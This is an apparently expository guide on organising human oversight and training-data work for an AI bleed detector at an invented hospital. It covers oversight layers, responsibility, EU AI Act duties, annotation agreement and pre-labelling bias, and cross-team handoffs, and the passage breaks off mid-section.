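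The time set aside for oversight should match the workload. Suppose the tool processes 60 head scans a day and radiologists disagree with it on 5% of them. The safety officer then has 21 cases to review each week, which takes three and a half hours at ten minutes each. She also needs time to investigate patterns and incidents, so an hour on Friday afternoons would not be enough for her to oversee the tool properly.

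Putting a task in writing can't make the person assigned to it care about it, but the rest of the job can help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research on work design, suggests that overseers are more likely to have suitable intentions if their work is satisfying, though designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who have to file a report whenever they overrule a system may let a bad output stand if they fear they can't justify their decision. The hospital could avoid this by asking for the same short note whether the safety officer withdraws the tool or leaves it running after a warning.

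### Three layers of oversight

One person can rarely meet all the conditions for every risk, so Gaube and colleagues' framework divides oversight into layers. The task layer includes the work, the AI system, its users and their organisation. Real-time overseers watch this work and correct individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

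All overseers follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can also pass problems between layers, for example when a radiologist who has overruled several similar results asks the systemic overseers to investigate. The layers describe roles, and one person may hold more than one. A radiologist who uses the tool and corrects it is both a user in the task layer and a real-time overseer.

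Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template. It has fields for the goals and risks of the task, the AI system's functions and known failures, the users' skills and discretion, and the rules they work under. For each layer of oversight, it also has fields for the oversight task, the supporting technology, the personnel and the organisation, followed by an entry for each step of the cycle. People filling it in can leave out whatever doesn't apply.

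#### Trying out the template

Gaube and colleagues applied the template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, software transcribes applicants' recorded interviews and scores their suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks whether the software is adequate for each applicant, a technician monitors its overall performance, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

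Filling in the template revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which two of the formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues do not identify the two, but the completed template shows how this could happen between the technician and the compliance officers, who can both stop the scoring software. Everyone has instructions to report to the other layers and to intervene at their own discretion. If the technician notices falling scores for one group and reports them, he can reasonably think he has done his part, and the compliance officers can reasonably wait for him to fix what looks like a technical fault.

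Several people should have the authority to stop a system, because a dangerous system may need to be stopped when only one of them is present. But each warning should be assigned to one named person, who must respond by a deadline. Role definitions that list only what people may do don't assign this duty to anyone.

The problem also occurs outside hiring. The air traffic case lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as a way oversight can fail, and the diagnostic case lists diffusion of responsibility among its systemic risks. Insulin delivery is difficult for a different reason, because the real-time overseer is usually the patient, or a parent without medical training. These overseers can override the pump at any time, but they may be tired of its alarms or trust it more than their own symptoms.

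The trial is an encouraging sign that people can use the template, but it provides little evidence that the template makes oversight safer. Small teams of the paper's co-authors, who knew the framework and the fields, filled in the template for example cases. They did not compare it with another method or measure whether it helped overseers catch more errors.

### The template for the CT tool

At the hospital, the task is to find bleeds in emergency head scans quickly. The main risks are missed bleeds, late readings and unnecessary treatment. The bleed detector is less reliable on blurred images, on patients who have had brain surgery and on scans from unfamiliar machines. Radiologists can disregard the detector's result, but they work under time pressure, particularly at night.

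The table below fills in the oversight layers and adds a last row to the template to address the problem in the hiring case.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight task | Catch errors that affect this patient | Find patterns of error across patients and versions | Keep the tool's use within the law, contracts and its approved purpose |
| Technology | The tool's probability beside the scan | Log of disagreements and monthly sample of reread scans | Audit trail and incident register |
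| Personnel | Radiologist on duty | Clinical safety officer | Compliance officer |
| Organisation | Reports disagreements to the safety officer | Consults the neuroradiologist and the lead developer | Reports to the hospital's management |
| Monitor | Each scan, at the time of reading | Weekly, and daily for two weeks after a release | Quarterly, and after a serious incident |
| Assess risk and decide | Could this error change the patient's treatment? | Is this chance, or a fault with one type of bleed or scanner? | Does this breach a requirement? |
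| Intervene | Disregard the result and alert the emergency team | Withdraw the tool or request retraining | Order retraining or forbid a use |
| Duty to act | Report any bleed with a low score the same day | After two similar misses in a month, withdraw the tool or record why not | Stop any unapproved use within a day |

The completed table shows a weakness in the real-time layer. The radiologist has the most direct view of the tool's errors but can correct them only after reaching the scan. If the tool gives a bleed a low probability, the scan may wait at the bottom of the list for an hour, and the radiologist has no reason to look for it sooner. The hospital could reduce this risk by moving any unread scan to the top after a fixed time, such as thirty minutes, regardless of its score.

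The agent that develops new versions needs a separate template because it has different users and risks. The lead developer would oversee it in real time. His role definition would have to cover access to the agent's logs, authority to stop its runs, and a rota that gives him time to sleep.

### The moral crumple zone

Suppose a patient comes to harm while a scan waits in the list. The hospital's policy states that a radiologist reads every scan, so an investigator might well blame the radiologist on duty. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

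Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had mistakenly left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

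News reports blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers who had encouraged staff to cut corners in testing valves, and the regulators who neglected valve maintenance. She does not deny that the operators' actions made the accident worse.

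The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a more recent example. Her job was to monitor the automated driving system and take over in an emergency, and she faced possible criminal charges for the death.

An organisation should hold people responsible only for what they could have prevented, so it must give them knowledge as well as authority. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the authority to override the last automatic safeguard, and they used it disastrously because their instruments misled them. Sterz and colleagues provide a better test than authority alone. They consider people morally responsible for an outcome if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. An effective overseer meets these three conditions and also has fitting intentions. If an overseer lacked causal power, epistemic access or self-control,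 blame belongs at least partly with whoever designed or staffed the role.

The radiologist fails this test for the hour before reading the scan. The hospital can use the thirty-minute limit to give the radiologist more control, and it can make the product owner responsible for delays within the limit because she approved the ranking. The radiologist remains responsible for an error that is plain once the scan is open, since the concept doesn't excuse overseers who could have acted and chose not to.

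Nominal control may also change how overseers see themselves. In a study of people overseeing drones, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than those with a choice. These perceptions don't show that powerless overseers perform worse, but people who think they can't affect the result have little reason to pay attention.

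Defining an operator's role creates a record, written before any accident, of what the operator could see and do, although a newspaper may still blame the nearest operator.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires part of this for high-risk systems. Under the Act, providers develop a system or have it developed, then market it or put it into service under their own name, while deployers use it. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use may be both.

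Article 14 deals mainly with the design of the system. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must make high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

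- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions in law enforcement and border control. Separate checks matter because two people who check together can each rely on the other. Recital 73, which explains the law without creating duties of its own, also calls for built-in limits that the system can't override, where appropriate (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*).

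Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. Deployers must also ensure that input data are relevant and representative, as far as they control them. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds the duties to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, inform the relevant parties of risks, and suspend use where necessary. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

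These duties match the first three conditions of Sterz and colleagues fairly well. The law barely addresses intentions directly, although its penalties give organisations a reason to take oversight seriously. Sterz and colleagues, who examined the version the European Parliament approved in 2024, criticise Article 14 as a loose collection of very specific and very vague items. They note that it requires an understanding of the system's output but doesn't mention its input. Neither article mentions a deputy or protected working time, though a court could perhaps read both into "support". Article 14 applies while a high-risk system is in use, so it would cover a high-risk bleed detector more clearly than the agent that trains new versions of it.

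The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that they were due on 2 August 2026, but that the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are part of products under EU safety legislation. The later date probably applies to the hospital's tool if it counts as a medical device, but the hospital should have a lawyer confirm this. In October 2026 the Commission's website still displayed the text as consolidated on 27 July. Legislators have already moved the deadline once, so organisations should check the current text before planning around either date.

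### Which expertise an overseer needs

The law requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence but does not define it. An overseer of the hospital's agent could know about brain scans, machine learning or both. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some evidence on this choice. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people worked with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026.

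A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, rather than in programming, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python would count as an expert if they could specify exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case it handles wrongly. A session was a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their aim and found at least one piece of hard evidence for it, such as passing tests.

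Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users with intermediate or higher expertise in 28% to 33%. In sessions where something went wrong, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, and everyone else 5% to 7%. These comparisons hold constant the type of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user had a software job.

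Working in software made a smaller difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Anthropic concludes that subject knowledge matters more than a coding background, and that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit. This gives some reason to let the neuroradiologist direct the agent's work on particular kinds of bleed, even if she can't program.

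Anthropic's analysis is weaker evidence about who should oversee the agent. The model inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't observe whether anyone used the resulting code or whether it worked in practice. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, including agents that run unattended, like the hospital's at night.

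Success in a session also differs from success in oversight, because the users wanted to complete a task, while an overseer sometimes has to notice that the task is wrong or the tests are misleading. For example, the version of the detector that missed thin bleeds would have passed its tests and could have counted as a verified success.

Someone who knows the field may also miss technical faults. In the typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. If the hospital's agent accidentally trained a version of the model on the scans reserved for testing, the neuroradiologist would see an excellent score and might not know why it was worthless. The lead developer could find that fault but would probably miss a medically absurd label.

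The hospital therefore needs both kinds of knowledge and is unlikely to find them in one person. It can ask the neuroradiologist to learn how the team separates training scans from test scans, and ask the lead developer to sit in on scan readings until he knows which kinds of bleed are easy to miss. Each person's role definition should then name the other as the first contact for questions outside their own field, and reserve time for answering the other's questions.

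## Coordinating developers, annotators and domain experts on training data

The hospital's agent learns what a bleed is from the trainees' labels on archived scans. The trainees, the neuroradiologist and the developers each lack something the others know. For example, if a scan has no marks, the developers can't tell whether the trainee saw no blood or saw some and thought it didn't count. The team has to clear up such misunderstandings before training, because afterwards they look like ordinary properties of the data.

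### From a definition to a set of labels

At the invented hospital, a workable procedure would have eight steps.

1. Define the label. The product owner and the neuroradiologist write down what counts as a bleed, and whether annotators label the whole scan, each slice or each separate bleed.
2. Write guidelines with hard cases. The neuroradiologist collects about thirty scans that a sensible trainee might get wrong, such as thin bleeds, old blood, and calcium deposits that look like blood. Each comes with the right answer and the reason for it.
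3. Run a pilot. Two radiologists label the same 100 scans separately. If they can't apply the guidelines consistently, the trainees probably can't either.
4. Measure agreement. The developers compare the two sets of labels.
5. Discuss the disagreements. The radiologists explain their choices to the neuroradiologist, with a developer present.
6. Revise the guidelines. Every rule that comes out of the discussion goes into the text, with an example.
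7. Relabel. The radiologists try the new guidelines on fresh scans, because they will remember the ones they discussed. Someone also corrects any older labels that the new rules affect.
8. Record who decided. Each disputed label and each change of rule carries a name, a date and a reason.

The definition often takes longer than people expect. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure in *Who Annotates in NLP?* to record how research papers on language technology describe their annotation work. Their twelve annotators held pilots and long group discussions, at least two people labelled each paper independently, and a third person settled any disagreements that discussion could not resolve. They still dropped 20 of their 61 papers because they couldn't agree on how many separate annotation tasks a paper contained or it contained too many complicated ones. The 72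 tasks in the remaining papers cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €88 each.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the two radiologists in the pilot, A and B, produce these labels:

| | B: bleed | B: no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bleed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no bleed | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 scans, so the observed agreement p₀ is 0.80. But two people who labelled scans at random would also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

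κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each radiologist labelled the same share of scans as bleeds but chose them at random. Both would choose "bleed" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the scans and "no bleed" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means the radiologists achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

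More worryingly, the table shows that both radiologists saw a bleed on only 20 of the 40 scans where at least one did. The kappa is also imprecise, because a sample of 100 scans gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.71. A kappa of 0.60 in the next pilot could mean that the new guidelines helped or that the scans were easier.

Kappa can be low when one label is rare, even if annotators agree on most cases. If the radiologists agreed on 2 bleeds and 88 clear scans and disagreed on the other ten, with each calling five of them bleeds, their agreement would rise to 0.90 but kappa would fall to 0.23, because chance agreement would be 0.87. Kunilovskaya and colleagues obtained a negative value on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for a detail that papers hardly ever reported. They attribute it to the shortage of positive cases rather than to real disagreement. The hospital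 should therefore add extra thin bleeds to the pilot and calculate agreement on them separately.

High agreement between annotators, as measured by kappa, doesn't show that their labels are correct. If trainees all leave thin bleeds unmarked, they agree perfectly, and only other evidence, such as a follow-up scan, can reveal the mistake.

### Reading the disagreements

A kappa of 0.52 is too low for the hospital to start labelling its archive. Each radiologist should first reread the 20 disputed scans without seeing the other's label and write down a reason for each choice. The reasons usually help to show whether a disagreement comes from a vague guideline, a careless annotator or a real difference of judgement.

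If the guideline is vague, the disputes tend to involve the same kind of case. For example, 14 of the 20 scans might show thin bleeds that one radiologist marked and the other assumed were too small to count. The product owner and the neuroradiologist then have to decide whether such bleeds count and add the decision to the hard cases. Retraining either radiologist would be pointless, because neither broke a rule.

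A careless annotator makes mistakes on easy cases and contradicts their own earlier labels. Developers can check for this by slipping a few scans into the queue twice. They should also look at when the mistakes occurred, since an annotator who labels scans after a night shift may need rest more than retraining.

In a real difference of judgement, each radiologist is consistent and has good medical reasons. For example, the scan alone may not show whether a faint bright patch is blood or a flaw in the image. A rule such as "mark every bright patch" would raise kappa without making the labels more accurate. It is better for the hospital to look for other evidence and, if there is none, to keep both labels and mark the scan as uncertain.

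The direction of the disagreements matters too. If radiologist A had marked a bleed on all 20 disputed scans and B on none, kappa would be 0.55, almost the same as before. But the hospital would then know that A needs less evidence than B to mark a bleed, and could ask the neuroradiologist how much evidence to require.

### Whose judgement the labels express

When capable people disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the answer depends on why the developers asked for labels. The paper is about reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare a language model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

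Annotators can extend the designers' judgement by deciding cases as the designers would if they had the time. The designers may then overrule them freely. Annotators can also provide evidence about the world or about what a community thinks. The designers lack this information, so they would be irrational to ignore it. Finally, annotators can act as an authority, settling a question because they represent the people it affects. The designers then accept the result even if they disagree. Coyne thinks annotators can have such authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers have consented to it.

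These roles call for different working arrangements:

| | Extension | Evidence about a fact | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | People who judge as the designers do | People with relevant knowledge | A representative group, or people who know the community well | A random, representative group |
| Typical question | Which output fits company policy best? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
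| Is agreement a good check? | Yes, as is comparison with the designers' own labels | Yes | No, since people's views differ | No, for the same reason |
| Aggregation | One answer is usually enough | One answer is usually enough | Keep the percentages | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it treated annotators as an extension of its developers' judgment. The developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An Anthropic team that year treated its annotators more as a source of evidence. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them by how often they agreed with the team.

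Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose. If a company recruits annotators to represent the public and then removes those who disagree with its developers, the remaining group is no longer representative. If the company also tells the public that ordinary people shaped the model, it appears to share responsibility for decisions it made alone. Coyne bases these criticisms on published descriptions and philosophical argument, and leaves open how much they explain the problems with such training.

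The same distinction applies at the hospital, where different questions need different roles. The trainees extend the product owner's judgement when they apply her rule on whether old bleeds count. They provide evidence when they mark where the blood is, and she has no reason to overrule them unless she knows something they don't. If the hospital wants to know whether radiologists find the tool's warnings distracting, it should ask a broad group of them and keep the percentage who gave each answer. No annotator at the hospital has authority of their own. A panel of patients and staff could have authority over how many false alarms are acceptable, but only if the product owner agreed beforehand to accept the panel's decision.

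Coyne considers majority voting defensible for facts, reasoning that many fairly reliable judges are better than one. If three trainees are each right about 80% of scans and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But each trainee might be right about only 30% of thin bleeds, and the majority would then be right about only 22% of them. The hospital should therefore send thin bleeds to the neuroradiologist instead of taking a vote.

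### Getting annotators' questions to the developers

Guidelines can't cover every question, so annotators also need someone to ask. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. Seven internal annotators could reach the researchers by chat, email and video call. Forty external annotators worked through an outside company and sent all questions and feedback through its representative, who met the researchers once a week.

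Both groups wrote conversations to test software that answers questions from documents. For each question, the annotators checked the passages the software had retrieved, searched for better ones and corrected its answer. The researchers wanted difficult conversations, in which most answers needed correcting.

In the pilot, both groups made the conversations too easy. The internal group averaged 1.5 corrected answers per conversation and the external group 1.1. The researchers sent both groups clearer instructions and examples, and met with the internal annotators. Afterwards the internal group averaged 7.0 corrected answers and the external group 3.0. Much of this gap comes from length, since the internal conversations averaged 7.6 questions and the external ones 4.2. Per question, the internal group averaged about 0.9 corrections and the external group 0.7. At the final review, reviewers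 accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's, although the outside company had already rejected 309 of the 800 conversations its annotators wrote.

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the difference to closer feedback. The similar results in the pilot partly support this explanation, but they acknowledge that the study was not controlled. The internal annotators earned an hourly wage, whereas the external ones were paid for each accepted conversation and so had a reason to hurry. Most of the internal annotators had at least five years' experience, while most of the external ones who answered a survey had less than three. The internal annotators also did the reviewing, so they judged their own group's work.

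Direct contact with a few annotators can still help the rest. Many faults in the external annotators' early conversations came from difficulties that the internal annotators had already raised, so the researchers used the internal annotators' feedback to improve everyone's instructions. They also added automatic hints to the annotation software, such as one that appeared when a conversation had too little variety. However, hints may be a poor substitute for a person. When asked how much quality would suffer without the hints, the external annotators gave an average of 2.9 out of 5, and the internal annotators gave 4.3.

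The hospital could give its trainees a shared channel with the neuroradiologist and a developer, so that a trainee who wonders about thin bleeds has someone to tell. The neuroradiologist should answer questions about what a scan shows, because annotators who take such answers from a developer start to apply the developer's judgement instead of providing evidence. Any answer that amounts to a new rule should also go into the guidelines, since otherwise only the trainees who read the channel that day will see it.

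### Keeping a record

Suppose a new developer finds 300 unmarked thin bleeds in the archive. Before correcting them, he needs to know whether somebody decided to leave them out. Each label should therefore come with the annotator's name, the version of the guidelines, the labels given before any discussion, and the name of whoever settled any dispute. It should also show whether the annotator saw a model's suggestion.

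Researchers often leave details about annotation out of their papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, published between 2018 and 2025 at the main venues for language technology. Papers reported how they had recruited annotators for 90% of the tasks, but released guidelines for only 34% and mentioned training for 19%. The figure for expertise was 86.5%, but this includes the 40% of tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. Papers described how expert the annotators were for only about 47% of tasks.

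Reporting has improved. Papers from 2018 to 2021 released guidelines for 20% of tasks, and those from 2022 to 2025 for 40%. The share with some information about payment rose from 37% to 63%, but the share that gave the number of annotators per item fell from 69% to 63%. In 2022 the field introduced a checklist for authors that covers annotation, among other things. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate effect, and the earlier improvement slowed afterwards. Papers that built datasets reported more than papers that used people to evaluate a model's output, although the main claims of the latter often rest on those evaluations.

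Annotators may have received training that a paper doesn't mention, so these figures measure documentation rather than practice. They may also be too favourable, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

### Experts who only label

In the same data, the share of labelling tasks given to crowdworkers (people hired online for small jobs) fell from 47% to 25% between the two periods, while the share using highly expert annotators rose from 19% to 37%. These figures don't show whether the experts had any influence beyond their labels.

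In *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development*, Díaz and Smith (2023) reviewed 96 papers whose authors had involved experts or non-experts in building a machine learning system. Of these, 38 gave no explicit criteria for choosing these people. Others used "expert" for people with anything from academic study to personal experience of the subject. Even "medical expert" can mean a cardiologist or an eye doctor. In 25 papers, experts labelled data or were themselves recorded to produce it. Experts took part in decisions about what the system should do in only two papers, though the true number may be higher, since authors don't always mention informal advice.

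Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues had already studied the neglect of this work. In 2021 they introduced the term "data cascade" for a problem in the data that grows through later stages and is often discovered long afterwards, like the hospital's missing thin bleeds. They linked such problems to the lower status of data work compared with work on models. Díaz and Smith summarise a 2022 study by Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan as finding that developers failed to recognise domain experts' knowledge, treated them as non-essential and deskilled their work by using them as data collectors. Bainbridge's plant operators lost skills because automation left them little chance to practise, whereas these developers designed jobs that never used the experts' skills.

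The hospital can avoid this by having the neuroradiologist help define the labels, set the objective and analyze errors, as well as review disputed scans. It should also define expertise, preferably by a test on hard cases rather than by job title, because a senior radiologist who mainly reads knee scans may do worse on the test than a well-trained junior.

### Suggestions from a model

Labelling is slow, so developers often use pre-labelling, in which a model labels the data first and annotators correct it. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects annotators who know the field. They recruited 18 clinicians, of whom four had finished medical school and 14 were in their third or fourth year. The clinicians had to find medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to a concept in a standard list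 of over 400,000.

At first, the software suggested ten concepts whenever a clinician selected a term. This cut the median time per term from six seconds to three, with no overall loss of accuracy. But the researchers had removed the correct concept from some lists where the clinicians would have expected to find it. The clinicians who saw these lists labelled 53% of the affected terms correctly, compared with 76% for the other clinicians. Many of them chose a nearly correct concept instead.

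In the next stage, the software marked and labelled some terms in advance. The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong labels. The effect on unmarked terms was more serious. Clinicians who received suggestions found a median of 58% of the unmarked terms, compared with 74% for those who worked without suggestions. Only three people worked without them, so this comparison is weak on its own. But the clinicians with suggestions also did 12% worse on average than in the previous stage, while those without improved by 4%. All those with suggestions believed that the marks had made the remaining terms easier to find. The decline was unrelated to their earlier accuracy, so hiring better annotators might not prevent it.

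The marks also saved little time. A correct mark saved about two seconds and a wrong one added about five. Since 81% were correct, the marks saved roughly 0.7 seconds each on average.

Pre-labelling would be risky at the hospital because the current detector marks the bleeds it can already find. If the trainees add fewer of their own, thin bleeds stay unmarked, and the next version learns to miss them too. Levy and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop and suggest two remedies, neither of which they tested. One annotator could work without suggestions before a second uses them to fill gaps, or the software could plant wrong suggestions and alert annotators who accept them. The hospital could measure the problem by hiding the marks on a random tenth of the scans. If trainees find more of the bleeds the detector missed when its marks are hidden, the marks are making them less thorough.

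Explaining the suggestions may not solve the problem. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations helped annotators judge how far to trust a model, but also biased them towards its judgement and required more mental effort. In active learning, the model chooses the examples that people label, usually those it is least certain about, which can reduce the amount of labelling considerably. But a detector that confidently gives thin bleeds a low probability will seldom choose scans that contain them, so the hospital would need to add some scans at random.

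### Language models as annotators

Some developers use a language model instead of a human annotator to label data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the guidelines that experts had used for five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine, and compared the models' answers with the experts' agreed labels. Four general models scored between 64% and 69% on average. Within law, their scores ranged from 43–47% on one dataset to 84–87% on another. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered all four averages. Tseng and colleagues did not recruit new human annotators, so it is unclear how often a single expert would have matched the agreed labels.

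They also let three models discuss their answers. Accuracy improved and agreement became almost perfect, but in some cases the models still reached a wrong answer when one of them had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, rarely changed its label even when another model was correct. Agreement among models, like agreement among trainees, therefore does not guarantee that a label is correct.

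Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. In the 2026 study by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, while human annotators matched one another 79.2% of the time. This comparison favours the model because the final labels were cleaner than any individual's. Against individual annotators' labels, the model scored 74.8%. It processed all 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 each. The human labels had cost €88 per task, but that price included double labelling and discussion, and the labels were needed to judge whether the model could be trusted.

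The hospital could use a language model to check the trainees' labels instead of replacing them. Radiologists wrote a report on every archived scan when they first read it, long before anyone wrote the labelling instructions. With the compliance officer's approval, a model could find scans that the trainees left unmarked but whose reports mention a bleed, and send them to the neuroradiologist. These scans would probably include many of the thin bleeds.

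## Coordinating requirements, evaluation and release across roles

Careful labelling achieves little if the developers then train the model for the wrong purpose, or if nobody with medical knowledge sees the results before release. At the invented hospital, each new version of the bleed detector depends on three handoffs, where one group starts from another's finished work. Each handoff requires certain people to meet and pass on a document, and someone must have the right to refuse the document.

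| Handoff | Who must meet | Document | Who can refuse | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From need to requirement | Product owner, neuroradiologist, clinical safety officer, lead developer | Requirements sheet | Lead developer, if the data can't support a requirement | The model scores well, but radiologists don't find it useful |
| From model to evaluation | Lead developer, neuroradiologist, clinical safety officer | Datasheet and draft model card | Neuroradiologist, if the test can't answer the medical question | Nobody can explain a score or say what to do about it |
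| From evaluation to release | Product owner, clinical safety officer, compliance officer, with the neuroradiologist and lead developer to explain the results | Completed model card and release record | Clinical safety officer or compliance officer | A fault that someone could have seen in the results reaches patients |

### From need to requirement

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) reports interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations, held before coding agents existed. Teams had to collaborate mainly on requirements, training data and building the model into a product. Disagreements about data were the most common complaint. One interviewee had received a 50-row spreadsheet to build a model from.

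Thirteen of the organisations built a model first and designed a product around it. Their developers tended to neglect everything except the model, and one team's customers liked the results but not the way the system worked. Another thirteen started from a product, and some made promises without asking the data scientists. One project manager wanted to claim that the model would produce no false positives. The remaining two developed model and product in parallel and reported fewer problems, plausibly because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early, though two organisations are too few to prove this.

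The model's developers rarely received requirements for anything other than accuracy and data security. Only two interviewees from these teams had received a requirement about fairness. Nobody tested qualities that had not been requested, and the developers usually felt no responsibility for checking speed, memory use or fairness.

"Detect bleeds accurately" would therefore be a poor requirement for the hospital. A better one sets testable limits. For example, the tool may move at most 10% of clear scans to the top of the reading list, it must return a result within two minutes, and its miss rate must not rise in any of five listed patient groups. The lead developer should refuse a limit that he can't test. If the archive contains only 12 bleeds in children, even a version that finds all 12 could have a true miss rate as high as 22%, so he can't promise a miss rate of 5%. The product owner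 then has to find more scans of bleeds in children or exclude children from the tool's purpose.

Software engineers and data scientists need to keep coordinating after a project's initial meetings. Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues (2024) studied a project that used machine learning to propose settlements in legal disputes in Rio de Janeiro in *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*. Everyone on the team had attended meetings about the rules of the business, but the six software engineers and two data scientists then worked in separate groups. Each group had its own planning and daily meetings and did not always know what the other was doing. Their plans were inaccurate, and they discovered errors late, when they connected the model to the rest of the system. The requirements also kept changing. The team first wanted the model to be as flexible as possible, then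 realised that people would not accept such unpredictable results. The study is based on only four interviews about one project, though its findings closely resemble those of Nahar and Lewis.

Busquim and Lima (2024), in *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, asked seven practitioners which tasks most needed collaboration and which remedies would help. The participants thought collaboration was particularly important for defining access to data and deploying the model, and they favoured clear responsibilities and concise documents. These are opinions from a small group, five of them data scientists, and nobody measured whether the remedies worked.

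Employers appear to want people who can coordinate across roles. Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, analysed 500 job postings for machine learning roles and 500 for software engineering. Employers asked for collaboration, mostly across roles, in 88.6% of the machine learning postings and for communication in 72.2%. They named the people the candidate would communicate with in fewer than half of the postings that mentioned communication. Postings show what employers ask for, which may differ from what their teams do, since an employer that asks for communication skills may still put its data scientists in a separate group.

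### Bringing experts into the evaluation

In several of the organisations that Nahar and Lewis studied, developers evaluated their models only occasionally and without a plan, which made other teams reluctant to adopt them. Many developers considered their work finished once they delivered an accurate model, and the product teams had no plan for testing the complete system either. Teams also misunderstood each other because data scientists used "performance" to mean accuracy, while software engineers understood it as speed.

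Domain experts can supply the missing standard, but involving them takes more than inviting them to a meeting. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. One of the researchers joined the team for 12 weeks in 2025. The three developers wanted examples of good advice from the university's teaching consultants to train and evaluate the chatbot.

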